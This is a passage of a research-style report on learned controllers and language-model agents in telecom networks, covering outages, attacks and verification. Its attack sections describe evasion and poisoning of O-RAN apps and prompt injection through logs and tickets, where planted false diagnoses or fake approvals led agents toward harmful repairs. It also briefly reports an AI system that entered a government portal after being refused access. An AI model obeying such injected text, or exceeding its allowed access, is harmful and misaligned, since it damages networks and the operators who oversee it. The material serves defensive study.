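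Large outages also create conditions that are unlikely to appear in a learned controller's training data. Logs of ordinary traffic contain no example of 125 million phones trying to reconnect at once. An operator could simulate such a recovery, but only if its engineers had anticipated it.

### What official statistics show

In the European Union, operators report significant incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to the cybersecurity agency ENISA. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) analyses 188 incidents from 2024, including some from two countries outside the EU. It measures impact in user-hours, the number of people affected multiplied by the hours of service they lost.

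| Main cause | Incidents | User-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 (60%) | 548 million |
| Human error | 35 (19%) | 402 million |
| Natural events | 25 (13%) | 605 million |
| Malicious acts | 15 (8%) | 184 million |

In the report's more detailed breakdown, cable cuts were the most common specific cause, with 41 incidents and 331 million lost user-hours. Faulty software changes or updates caused 29 incidents but the largest loss, which the report gives as both 515 million and 524 million user-hours. That is about 18 million per incident, compared with 8 million for a cable cut. In 2023, faulty software changes had accounted for 2,731 million of the 3,906 million user-hours lost to all causes.

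British figures look very different. Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, received 616 reports of non-malicious disruptions in the year to September 2025. Operators blamed hardware failure for 45% of them and faulty software changes for only six, or 1%. These figures include many small faults and count every incident equally, so faulty software changes could still cause much of the harm. Britain alone reported more than three times as many incidents as all the countries in the ENISA analysis, so the two datasets clearly use different thresholds.

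Neither the FCC's account of the AT&T outage nor its follow-up advice includes a comparable breakdown. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024) warns, based on recent outage data, that changes to live networks need careful preparation. It adds that missing reviews and approvals contributed to recent outages. Every recommended practice that could have prevented or reduced AT&T's outage had existed for nearly a decade or longer.

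### Why it is hard to blame a learned controller

None of the published cause categories separates learned controllers from other software, or even automated changes from manual ones. ENISA counts some faulty software changes as system failures and others as human errors. If a learned program recommended a bad setting and an engineer approved it, the operator could accurately record the cause as a human error, a faulty change or a design error.

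Details of outages often stay private. Operators must report major outages to the FCC, but it presumes the reports are confidential. ENISA removes the names of operators and countries. Public descriptions can also be very brief. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following voice service interconnect outages* (2025) says only that a "software issue" led to a UK-wide disruption that July, a term that could cover a fault in almost any kind of program.

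Even staff with full access can misjudge the cause of an outage while it is happening. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, and Rogers needed 14 hours to find the change responsible. An outsider who knows only that an operator uses AI and that its network failed has much weaker evidence. To show that a learned controller caused the outage, an investigator would need its version, inputs and the commands it sent, along with good reason to think the network would have kept working without those commands.

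The UK regulator Ofcom states in *Further findings from our latest look at the nation's connectivity* (2026) that developments in AI have increased threats to the resilience of communications networks. However, it does not link AI to a particular outage or explain whether it means attackers' use of AI or network operators' use of it.

### Does automation prevent more outages than it causes?

Better automatic safeguards would have helped in several of these cases. The FCC concluded that a suitable control in neighbouring equipment would have prevented the AT&T outage. Within 48 hours, AT&T had scanned its network for equipment that lacked this control and added it. Xona Partners concluded that an overload limit could have prevented the Rogers failure, and recommended tools that automatically return routers to their earlier settings after a bad change.

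Leaving changes to people also has risks. In SC Media's *AT&T outage blocked more than 25,000 emergency calls, says FCC*, an expert named Ellis argues that safe, automated deployment of network hardware is difficult to build, so people often trigger failures. On this view, too little automation partly caused the AT&T outage.

Automation's successes are less well documented than its failures. DynamoDB uses hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which its automation updates as hardware fails or new capacity becomes available. AWS published a long account of the night this automation failed, but companies do not usually write one each time such a system works around a broken server. Ofcom does report that many smaller incidents ended automatically or after a remote reset, but it does not give separate figures for the two, so the share that automation resolved alone is unknown.

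Trends in outages are difficult to interpret. Naydenov and colleagues found that user-hours lost fell by more than half between 2023 and 2024, although reported incidents rose from 156 to 188. They suggest that outage management and infrastructure may have improved. A few exceptionally damaging software changes in 2023 could also explain the drop, because losses linked to faulty software changes fell by about 2,200 million user-hours, slightly more than total losses did. Many countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, which adds smaller incidents to the count.

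In Britain, reports of non-malicious disruptions fell from 1,518 to 616 in a year, but Ofcom attributes much of this drop to the replacement of copper phone lines and changes in how some operators classify incidents. Mobile Europe's *Romania's telcos are fixing faults faster* reports that outages in Romania were shorter in 2024. But 798 of the country's 861 incidents had external causes such as power cuts and damaged cables, so quicker repairs by electricity companies or field crews might explain the shorter outages.

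A better test would randomly assign similar network changes to an automated process or to the usual manual one. The operator would count every change, including those that caused no trouble, and compare the user-hours lost. This would work for small faults but not for the largest ones, because an automated change that crashed a shared core would also cut off customers in the manual group. To measure the largest faults, the operator would need to compare networks with separate cores, ideally by introducing automation to them at different times in random order.

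Large outages are also so rare that a short trial would probably miss them. If an operator makes *n* independent changes without a major outage, the 95% upper limit on the risk per change is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 changes without a major outage, and the count would have to restart after a significant redesign of the controller.

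Pooling records from many operators would produce an answer sooner. For each incident, operators would need to report whether a person, a fixed program or a learned controller had proposed, approved and carried out the change. They would also need to report how many changes they made in each of these ways, because a rise in outages from automated changes might otherwise mean only that operators had automated more changes.

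## Attacks on learned controllers and agents

The outages in the previous section began with mistakes, but an attacker could exploit some of the same weaknesses. A learned controller acts on the data it receives, so anyone who can change the data may be able to change the action. The controller then sends the harmful command itself, with valid credentials, so the attacker does not need to break into it. An attacker may need control of an operator's database to falsify a measurement, but planting text in a log may require only a request to a public website.

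### Misleading a congestion controller

A sender's congestion control relies on its own measurements of delay and loss. An attacker would need control over part of the sending computer to change those measurements, and could then probably slow the traffic directly. Changing the conditions on the link is easier, because everyone who shares the link affects how much capacity is left for the others.

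*CCLab* describes tests of both on emulated links. A program learned by trial and error how to make each controller waste capacity, either by altering the controller's lowest measured round-trip time by up to 50%, or by varying the link's capacity between 1 and 96 megabits per second. The learned controllers were Orca and Canopy, a similar design whose training includes formal checks on its behaviour. The table gives the share of capacity each controller used before and during the worst attack.

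| Controller | Type | False delay readings | Hostile changes in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 94% → 92% | 90% → 83% |
| Orca | Learned | 81% → 74% | 96% → 83% |
| Vegas | Conventional | 71% → 60% | 65% → 48% |
| BBR | Conventional | 81% → 67% | Not tested |
| Cubic | Conventional | Not tested | 95% → 76% |
| TCP Illinois | Conventional | Not tested | 99% → 80% |
| TCP LP | Conventional | Not tested | 86% → 56% |

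Some of the false readings could not occur on a real network. For example, a minimum delay of half the true value would mean packets arrived sooner than the path allows. These results show how much each controller depends on one measurement, but they are weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

The changes in capacity are barely physically possible. When the program could choose any value, it jumped between the two extremes, so the researchers limited the average change per step to 48 megabits per second, which is still half the range. The "before" figures come from random changes under the same limit, so the drop reflects the choice of bad moments, not just an unsteady link.

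On this evidence, learned congestion control is less fragile than several conventional rules. Orca and Canopy kept up with the link's changing capacity because they adjusted their sending windows more sharply than the others. TCP LP, which is designed to yield to other traffic, slowed down when delay built up and then recovered too slowly to use the next burst of capacity.

Utilisation does not capture all of the harm, however, because Orca's queuing delay rose from 13 to 62 milliseconds under the attack designed for it. The tests also kept the link's own delay fixed. According to the paper, changes in that delay should matter less, but Mazilu and colleagues found that Orca responds to a longer route as if it were congestion, so an attacker who could alter routes might do more damage.

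Retraining Orca with adversarial traces as a fifth of its training set raised its utilisation from 85% to 92% under the attack designed for it. The retraining also lengthened the queue in ordinary use, where delay on synthetic test traces rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

### Malicious apps in the radio network

O-RAN controllers let apps from different companies share a store of measurements. An attacker who gets an app installed, or takes over a supplier's app, may be able to see another app's inputs and decisions. If the permissions are too loose, the attacker can also alter the measurements before the other app reads them.

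An attacker can mislead a controller with small changes to its inputs because the changes add up. Suppose a program switches off a frequency band when 50 load readings, each between 0 and 1, total less than 20. If the true total is 20.5, an attacker who lowers every reading by 0.02 brings it to 19.5, and the program switches the band off. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.14. A controller that works well with noisy data can therefore still be easy to mislead on purpose.

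*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on two learned apps. The malicious app had no information about how either model worked. It built an imitation of each model from observed inputs and decisions, then used it to find changes to the inputs that would mislead the original. This attack did nearly as well as an earlier one that used full knowledge of the model, so keeping a model secret seems to offer little protection. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) had also used a malicious xApp to alter stored data.

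One attack targeted an xApp that detects radio interference, running on a testbed with real radio transmission and a jammer. The attack caused the xApp to miss the jamming. The base station therefore kept using a fixed encoding when it should have adapted, so errors rose and data rates fell.

Computing a separate change for each measurement took between 1.4 and 4 seconds, but the xApp decides within one second, so most measurements reached it unaltered. Using a single change prepared in advance avoided this delay. At the largest size tested, that change cut the xApp's accuracy to between 36% and 76%, depending on the imitation used. At a fifth of that size, accuracy was still between 90% and 99%.

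The other target was an rApp that switches cells off to save energy, tested on 40 days of load data from a city's mobile network. With the imitation that worked best, the largest changes caused a wrong decision 90% of the time and the attacker's chosen decision 69% of the time. With changes a fifth as large, those rates were 25% and 15%. In an emulated network, the attack switched off two of six capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the cell that provides basic coverage, and download throughput dropped suddenly.

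These success rates do not show that customers could cause the same errors by how they use their phones. A malicious app editing the database could enter combinations of numbers that real traffic could not produce, such as reporting a cell as almost idle while its phones were downloading heavily. *Rogue Cell* (2025) studies a different attacker, an untrusted cell that targets the xApp that steers phones between cells.

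### Why vetting and tougher training are not enough

O-RAN's rules require apps to have certificates and signed software packages. These show who supplied an app and whether anyone has altered it since, but not what it will do once installed. Gajjar and colleagues note that harmful code can lie dormant during vetting, and that most controllers do not monitor an app's behavior after installation. They compare the problem to phone app stores, where malicious apps still get through despite years of screening.

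Tighter permissions would help more directly, because an app with read-only access cannot alter what other apps read. But some rApps clean or combine measurements for other apps, so they need write access. Read access can also be enough to do harm. Gajjar and colleagues describe an experiment in which an authorised outside user of a network's radio analytics passed those analytics to a jammer. The jammer could then disrupt service about as well as one that was always on, while using much less energy.

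Other defenses try to make the models themselves harder to mislead. Training the interference xApp on altered examples forced the attacker to make changes nearly twice as large, but the attack still succeeded. Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs to smooth its decisions, helped less. Neither defense slows the app's decisions. The result for altered examples may overstate the protection, because the defenders built their examples with the same kind of imitation model that the attacker used.

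### Corrupting the training data

An attacker can also interfere earlier, while the controller is learning. The attacker needs either access to a supplier's training data or a way to feed false reports into telemetry that the operator later uses for retraining. The effect lasts longer than that of a false reading, because the controller keeps the bad policy until somebody retrains it on clean records. The corrupted controller may also pass every test, because some corrupted models behave normally until a particular pattern appears in their inputs.

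*Rogue Cell* lists an attack on O-RAN in which an intruder between two components corrupted an xApp that divides capacity among slices. This example makes the danger credible, but operators cannot tell from it how much service they might lose.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for any single source that contributes far more than its share of the data. Suppose a controller has 10,000 genuine reports on a handover setting, and 2% of them are failures. One hostile device adds 500 false failures, which raises the apparent rate to 6.7% and could make the controller abandon a good setting. If the operator counts at most ten reports per device, the rate rises only to 2.1%. This limit protects much less against an attacker with hundreds of devices.

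### Hostile text in logs and tickets

Language-model agents are also vulnerable because outsiders can write some of the text they read, such as server logs. When a web request fails, the server often logs the address or username that caused the error, so anyone can put a sentence in the log without an account.

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues planted text to mislead agents that maintain computer systems. The text resembled a diagnosis, giving a plausible cause for the errors and recommending a repair that would weaken the system, for example by replacing a program with an older version that has a known security flaw. The tests covered three web applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The agents adopted the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials.

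These were isolated test systems, not telecom networks. A trial counted as a success if the agent only recommended the repair, which a person could still have refused. However, the agents often added accurate details of their own, such as the exact software version in use, which made the false diagnosis more convincing.

The researchers also tried ten standard texts that bluntly tell a model to abandon its task, in the setting where their own attack had been most successful. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half the runs. The researchers' own attack, a false explanation, is harder to reject because the agent's job is to find explanations. It also got past three commercial or research tools for detecting hostile instructions.

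Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, tested network operations more directly, with hostile text in tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages. Three small models each chose one action using mock tools, such as fetching logs or changing a configuration. Without any defence, they chose an unsafe action in 67.5% of cases when the text gave an obvious malicious order, and in 97.5% when it made a plausible false claim, such as that a manager had already approved the change.

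Attacks using false diagnoses succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. Stronger models may be less vulnerable, but neither study tested the latest ones.

An agent can do harm even if it has no power to act. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers a model that only labels and summarises security events. An outsider who gets the model to describe an intrusion as harmless may delay the staff who would have stopped it. The possible damage grows with the agent's authority. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) favours giving agents wide control of mobile networks, but warns that hostile text entering at the edge could spread through shared protocols to the core.

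### What protects an agent

Shayoni and colleagues compared several defences on 240 attacks, and tested some of them on legitimate changes as well.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 25.6% | 100% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model | 10.0% | Not tested |
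| Blocking all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Checking a separate approval record | 0% | 100% |

Warnings are unreliable because their effect depends on the model. With the same warning, Llama 3.1 still chose an unsafe action in 4% of attacks and Qwen 2.5 in 64%. Blocking every change is safer but prevents the agent from making repairs.

The approval check is ordinary software outside the model. Before a change goes ahead, it confirms that the operator's records contain an approval for that change, on that device, at that time. The design of the test nearly guaranteed the check's perfect score, since none of the false approvals was in the records. In practice, the check fails if an attacker can edit the records. It also does not help if the agent's false diagnosis persuades an engineer to approve the harmful change, which the attack by Pasquini and colleagues is designed to achieve.

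The researchers' own defence removes hostile text before the agent reads it. Software finds the parts of each log entry that a user could have written and replaces them with neutral labels, such as "User#12". This stopped every attack they had tested, with no practical loss in the agent's ability to repair faults. Someone must first identify every place where users' text can enter the logs, which took 12 to 132 templates per application, and any place they miss remains open to attack.

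Tickets are harder to clean than logs because the agent needs the customer's description as evidence, whereas it rarely needs the username in a log. An operator that wants an agent to read tickets has to accept some hostile text and limit what the agent can do after reading it.

### Checking the measurements

Authenticated telemetry lets a collector verify which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way. This would stop an intruder on the link between the device and the collector, but not an authorised app that alters the stored copy or an attacker whose text ends up in an accurate log.

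Cross-checking can catch some of what authentication misses. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends comparing the events that a source sent with those that arrived. An operator could also compare a base station's reported load with the traffic that the core network delivered through it. Such measures never agree exactly, so the check needs a tolerance, and an attacker can stay within it. In the earlier example, each reading was wrong by only two percentage points, so a check with a tolerance of five points would have passed them all. Gajjar and colleagues recommend monitoring the shared data and the behaviour of installed apps, but leave testing to future work, so it is unknown how many attacks this monitoring would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

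### Learned tools for defenders

Defenders use learned systems too. *Rogue Cell* lists two that detect phones flooding an O-RAN network with traffic. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) describes MobiLLM, a set of agents that works with such detectors and chooses a response. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026) presents a language model that drafts assessments of flooding attacks on the link between a base station's radio and its processing unit. The scores for these assessments still need to be checked against human experts.

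These tools could shorten the time between an attack and a response, but they read data that attackers can influence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent that investigates intruders who touch decoy files and is designed to treat the resulting logs as partly written by the intruder. The decoys increase the risk because they invite attackers to leave text that a defender will read.

### No confirmed attack on a live network

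None of these studies reports a confirmed attack of this kind on a live operator's network. The telecom breaches that Gajjar and colleagues cite were conventional and did not involve misleading a learned controller. Malware at SK Telecom exposed nearly 27 million user records, and intruders at NTT Com obtained information on almost 18,000 organisations. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, reports growing concern among operators about trusting agents, prompted by incidents such as an AI system that entered an Australian government portal after being refused access. That system exceeded its limits, with no sign of an outside attacker.

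The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because few operators gave learned systems much authority until recently, so attackers had little to gain. Operators could also mistake a successful attack for a poor decision by the system. If an rApp switched off the wrong cells, engineers would probably first suspect the model or an unusual crowd. To check for tampering, they would need a record of the exact inputs the rApp received and an independent copy of the measurements to compare them with.

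## Testing controllers and limiting what they can do

A tampered measurement and an ordinary mistake can lead to the same harmful command. Operators can guard against both by testing a controller before giving it authority and by limiting what its commands can do once it is running. The most complete tests are for router configurations, where software can check every possible packet before anyone changes the network.

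### What a configuration checker can prove

Batfish, an open-source program, checks router configurations before an operator installs them. It reads the configuration files, simulates the messages the routers would exchange, and works out each router's resulting forwarding table. It then uses those tables to search for any packet that would break a rule the operator has set, and gives an example if it finds one.

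Batfish analyses packets in groups because trying them one at a time would take too long. The destination address alone usually has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. Batfish represents each group with a binary decision diagram, which describes a set of packets through yes-or-no questions about individual bits. If the network treats every packet in a group alike, one calculation covers them all. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, report that their improvements made Batfish about a thousand times faster, so it can analyse networks with thousands of devices within minutes.

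*Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes three of the questions engineers can answer with Batfish: whether certain packets can reach a certain place, what path a packet would take, and which packets would reach different places in two versions of a network. The last is especially useful for reviewing a change. For example, an engineer who means to open one server to one group of users can check that nothing else becomes reachable or unreachable.

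*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the original paper on Batfish, applied such checks to the configurations of two large university networks. It tested them against three rules and found many violations of each. The universities' operators confirmed that most were errors and fixed several within a day.

The proof applies to the model of the network, which leaves out some causes of failure. When Rogers deleted a routing filter in 2022, a checker could have shown that the core routers would receive far more routes. It would not have predicted that they would crash unless its model also included how many routes they could handle. Similarly, a proof that packets can reach a server does not show that the links have enough capacity to carry them.

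### Why a neural policy is harder to check

A configuration produces one set of forwarding tables for a given set of conditions, but a learned controller keeps making decisions, and each decision affects the measurements it receives next. A verifier for the controller therefore has to consider sequences of decisions and every way the network might respond.

Even one decision can be hard to analyse. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) examines a version of Aurora, the early learned congestion controller, that has 30 inputs and 48 hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron either passes on a value or outputs zero, so there are up to 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) combinations. A verifier can rule out most of them in groups, but analysing five decisions in a row requires five copies of the neural network, with 240 hidden neurons in total.

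The tool whiRL 2.0 uses two methods. Bounded model checking starts from the controller's possible initial states and looks for bad behaviour within *k* steps, so it cannot rule out failures that take longer to appear. The other method, *k*-induction, looks for *k* consecutive steps of bad behaviour starting from any state. If it finds that no such sequence exists, then no run of any length can contain *k* consecutive steps of bad behaviour.

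Amir and colleagues used *k*-induction to prove two properties of Aurora. When its recent measurements show excellent conditions, with low delay and no loss, Aurora raises its rate at least once in any two consecutive steps. When they show poor conditions, it lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive steps. The first proof took a few seconds and the second about 4.5 hours.

Aurora failed a stricter requirement, that it never lower its rate in excellent conditions. An earlier version of whiRL 2.0 had found cases where it did, and the new version can calculate a limit on the size of the cut in such cases.

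The team also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same average reward and found that the copies responded differently to conditions outside their training. Bad decisions depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent values of one input in some copies, and on the values themselves in others. An operator that compared only average rewards would have missed these differences.

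The proofs depend on engineers translating each property correctly into mathematics, which is easy to get wrong. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a rival verifier, reports an error in whiRL's published results for Aurora and attributes it to a wrongly encoded property. The developers of whiRL confirmed the mistake. Even when the encoding is correct, a proof covers only the properties that engineers chose to check. Neither of the proved properties concerns other senders, so a controller could satisfy both and still take all the bandwidth on a shared link, as Aurora did in later tests.

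### Canopy: verification during training

If a finished controller fails verification, its developers have to train another, which may fail too. Canopy makes verification part of training instead. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of Canopy built on Orca, which adjusts the congestion window set by Cubic.

Orca multiplies Cubic's window by 2²ᵃ, where *a* is a number between −1 and 1 from its neural network, so it can shrink the window to as little as a quarter or enlarge it up to fourfold. In one test, Cubic computed a window of more than 100 packets on a link with spare capacity, and Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50. In another, errors of at most 5% in the delay measurements made Orca leave much of the link unused.

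Yang and colleagues trained one version of their controller to meet two requirements:

- if queuing delay has been consistently high, the window must not grow
- if queuing delay has been consistently low, the window must not shrink

They trained another version so that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay would change the window by no more than 1%.

The verifier takes a range of possible delays and calculates a range that is sure to contain every resulting output. Suppose a simple policy outputs 3*x* − 2*y*, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The verifier would calculate a range from −2 to 3. If *x* and *y* were always equal, the true range would be only 0 to 1. Because the calculated range can be too wide, a policy that fails the check may still behave correctly. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges makes the result more precise but takes longer. Yang and colleagues used five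 ranges per check in training and 50 in testing.

During training, the controller earns a higher score when more of its calculated output range meets the requirement. In the version tested most, this score made up a quarter of the reward, and Orca's ordinary reward made up the rest.

Canopy's guarantees still don't cover every situation. The verifier could certify the high-delay requirement at 50% to 66% of steps and the low-delay requirement at 62% to 71%, about two to six times as often as for Orca. For the version trained to tolerate measurement errors, it could certify 44% to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca. Canopy also performed better than Orca on links with large buffers, where its 95th-percentile queuing delay was 29% to 78% lower.

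Each certificate covers a range of delays, but only for the values of the other inputs, such as throughput and loss, measured at that moment. It also covers only one decision, so a series of certified decisions does not guarantee good throughput.

### MetaOpt: searching for the worst input

Another approach is to look for the conditions in which a method performs worst. Suppose an operator has the two links from the earlier example, with capacities of 10 and 5 gigabits per second, and sends all traffic north whenever it fits. At a demand of 3, the northern link is 30% full, while the best split would fill both links to 20%, a gap of ten percentage points. The gap is largest at a demand of 10, when the rule fills the northern link and the best split would fill both to 67%. Tests at typical demands could easily miss this worst case.

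MetaOpt automates this search for much larger problems. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents the tool, which takes a description of a simple rule and of either the optimum or another rule, then searches for the inputs with the largest gap between the two. The researchers applied it to traffic engineering, packet scheduling and packing items into containers. Patterns in the bad inputs helped them change one rule and reduce its gap by a factor of 12.5.

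MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of the rule. It also analyses a fixed input, such as one set of traffic demands, rather than a sequence in which each action affects what happens next. That makes it a poor fit for learned congestion control, where the outcome depends on the neural network, the sender's operating system and the queue over hundreds of round trips.

### ReGuard: measuring avoidable losses

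ReGuard avoids the need for a model by running the controller in a simulator or emulator. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, use it to look for conditions with high regret, which they define as

best reference method's reward − controller's reward,

with both rewards measured under the same network conditions. A search for low reward alone would tend to find outages in which every method fails. Regret is high only when the controller does badly and another method does well.

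For the congestion controller Sage, the reward at each step is

0.60 × share of capacity used + 0.25 × (shortest round-trip time ÷ current round-trip time) − 0.15 × loss.

Suppose a reference method fills the link but its queue doubles the round-trip time. Ignoring loss, its reward is 0.60 + 0.125 = 0.725. If Sage uses only 6% of the link and causes no queue, its reward is 0.036 + 0.25 = 0.286. The regret for that step is about 0.44.

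ReGuard tests a controller with a two-level search. At the outer level, a program trained by reinforcement learning creates a scenario by choosing the bandwidth, and sometimes the delay and loss, for each interval. At the inner level, ReGuard runs the reference methods in the same scenario and takes the highest reward. The regret, which is the gap between that reward and the controller's, becomes the outer program's reward, so the program learns to create harder scenarios for the controller. Operators can limit the search to conditions they consider realistic, for example by setting a maximum loss rate.

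The comparison is fair only if every method faces identical conditions. For Sage, ReGuard runs each method in a separate emulator with its own queue, changes all the links at the same time, and discards any step in which the emulators fall out of sync.

**The guarantee.** Hè and colleagues prove that

regret in the scenario found ≥ worst possible regret − ε − δ.

Here ε is how far the outer search falls short of the best result it could have found, and δ is how far the reference used in practice falls short of the best possible reference in the true worst case. For example, if the search finds a regret of 0.40, with ε at most 0.05 and δ at most 0.03, then the worst possible regret is at most 0.48.

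The proof assumes that these two limits exist, that all rewards are finite, and that the set of allowed scenarios contains a worst case. The limit on ε is the weakest of these assumptions, because Hè and colleagues do not claim that their search always comes within a known distance of the best answer, and an operator has no easy way to measure that distance. The failures the search finds are still real, because the controller did badly in a scenario where another method did well. ReGuard can therefore show that a controller's worst case is at least as bad as the failures it finds, but in practice it cannot rule out worse ones.

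Hè and colleagues ran their search on Sage, Pensieve (a video controller) and Park (which assigns incoming jobs to servers). They summarise the losses as 43% to 64% of achievable performance, although their detailed results give percentages only for Sage and Park. They give Pensieve's loss on a logarithmic scale, where each extra point means a loss ten times as large.

| Controller | Reference | Gap in ordinary tests | Gap in ReGuard's scenarios | Cut by first set of rules |
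|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Best choices for the next few chunks, with download speeds known in advance | 1.09 (log scale) | 4.84 (log scale) | 85% |
| Sage | Best of BBR, Cubic and NewReno | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80% |
| Park | Best of three simple rules | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79% |

In one scenario with a fast link and occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. Sage slowed down sharply in response to the losses, while BBR kept the link nearly full. This seems to conflict with the tests by Mazilu and colleagues, in which Sage tolerated random loss better than BBRv3. The difference could come from the timing of the losses, the speed of the link, or the version of BBR, since BBRv3 responds to loss more than the original does.

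Sage also recovered slowly after a sudden drop in capacity. When a link fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and needed more than nine seconds to regain half its earlier size. After the longest period at 5 megabits per second, Sage's window took almost two seconds to pass 100 packets, while BBR's was back above 1,000 within a second.

Park's mistake was simpler. In one group of scenarios it sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle.

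**Rules that correct risky actions.** ReGuard compares the controller's decisions with those of the reference that did better. It labels each decision as too aggressive, too cautious or not needing correction. A separate program then looks for simple conditions that predict these labels. One rule for Sage applies when loss is higher than in 95% of ordinary measurements, the round-trip time is in the lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. Loss is high but there is little sign of a queue, so the rule makes Sage send more aggressively.

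When a rule applies, ReGuard moves Sage's action by a small fixed amount. For Pensieve and Park, it excludes the unsafe options and lets the controller choose among the rest. If no rule applies, ReGuard leaves the action unchanged. With these checks, Sage uses about 50% of its 10-millisecond decision interval, up from 41%.

Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers and learned new rules from what it found. After three rounds, Sage's average gap had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%, and Park's from 33.5% to 2.4%. Park's starting gap here is lower than the 43.5% in the main results. Retraining worked less well than the rules. Fine-tuning Sage on difficult scenarios recovered only part of the loss and made it slower in ordinary conditions, where the rules slightly improved all three controllers.

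The rules did not work equally well on scenarios from other search tools. On scenarios from one such tool, Indago, they removed only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's. An operator should therefore test the protected controller with more than one search method.

Pensieve also could not have avoided some of its losses in a way that helped viewers. The reference it was compared with was given upcoming download speeds, which no real controller has. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve chose the highest quality when the link carried 1 kilobit per second. At that speed, even a four-second chunk of video at the lowest quality (300 kilobits per second) would take 20 minutes to download, so the viewer would probably have left whatever quality Pensieve chose.

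The Sage tests did not cover fairness between senders, so some corrections could turn out to be harmful. Heavy loss with a short round-trip time can mean that the path is full and has a small buffer. If Sage had only a small share of such a path, the rule described above could make it send more despite real congestion. All the tests used simulation or emulation, so the effect of the rules on customers' traffic is unknown.

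### Falling back to a simpler controller

Because no test covers every situation, operators also need limits that apply while a controller is running. Belter and Głąbowski trace one approach back to the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one. A monitor hands control to the simpler controller when it detects unsafe behaviour.

The monitor must hand over control early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a queue must stay below 100 packets, the learned controller could let it grow by 5 packets per millisecond, and detection and switching take 8 milliseconds. The queue could grow by 40 packets in that time, so the monitor must act before the queue reaches 60. The operator also needs a separate condition for returning control to the learned controller, or the two controllers could keep swapping.

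A simple fallback is not always safer, so the operator has to test it in the conditions that would trigger it. BBR would have been a good fallback for Sage in the scenario where Sage lost 94% of throughput, but Cubic would perform poorly on a path with frequent random loss.

It also has to test what happens if many fallbacks start at once, as they did in 2021 when all of Facebook's DNS servers withdrew their routes. If a bad measurement made every base station abandon its learned controller at the same moment, the sudden change could cause a new problem even if each fallback worked as designed.

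### Filtering each action

A filter lets the learned controller keep running the network but corrects individual actions. The safety shields for antenna tilt, for example, choose between the controller's proposal and an existing rule's. *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter with explicit guarantees for queues. It checks only the proposed action, so the proposal can come from a fixed rule, a neural network or a language-model agent.

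The filter runs at short, regular intervals, such as every millisecond. For each queue, it requires that

packets removed ≥ packets waiting + most that could arrive − maximum queue length.

Suppose a link can send 10 packets per interval and serves two queues, each of which can hold at most 14. The first has 12 packets waiting and could receive 6 more, so at least 4 must leave. The second has 5 waiting and could receive 4 more, so none have to leave. The controller proposes sending 1 packet from the first queue and 9 from the second. The filter changes this to 4 and 6, the closest allocation that keeps both queues within their limits.

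Sometimes no allocation meets all the limits. If the second queue needed to send 7 packets, the total would be 11, but the link could send only 10. Unless the operator allows enough packets to be dropped, the filter reports that the limits are infeasible, applies a best-effort action and records the shortfall, so that engineers can tell whether the problem is an overloaded network or a bad controller.

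The guarantee holds only if arrivals stay within the stated maximum, the estimate of the queue is not too low, and the equipment carries out a known minimum share of what the filter requests. If that share is 80%, the filter has to request 5 packets to be sure of sending 4. Late measurements make the filter more conservative, because it has to allow for all the packets that might have arrived since the measurement.

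When customers have no agreed traffic limit, Bilal and colleagues suggest estimating the maximum from recent arrivals, for example by taking the level that traffic stays below in 99.9% of intervals and adding a margin. Without the margin, traffic would exceed the estimate about once a second if the filter ran every millisecond. The system flags the intervals in which this happens and withdraws the guarantee for them.

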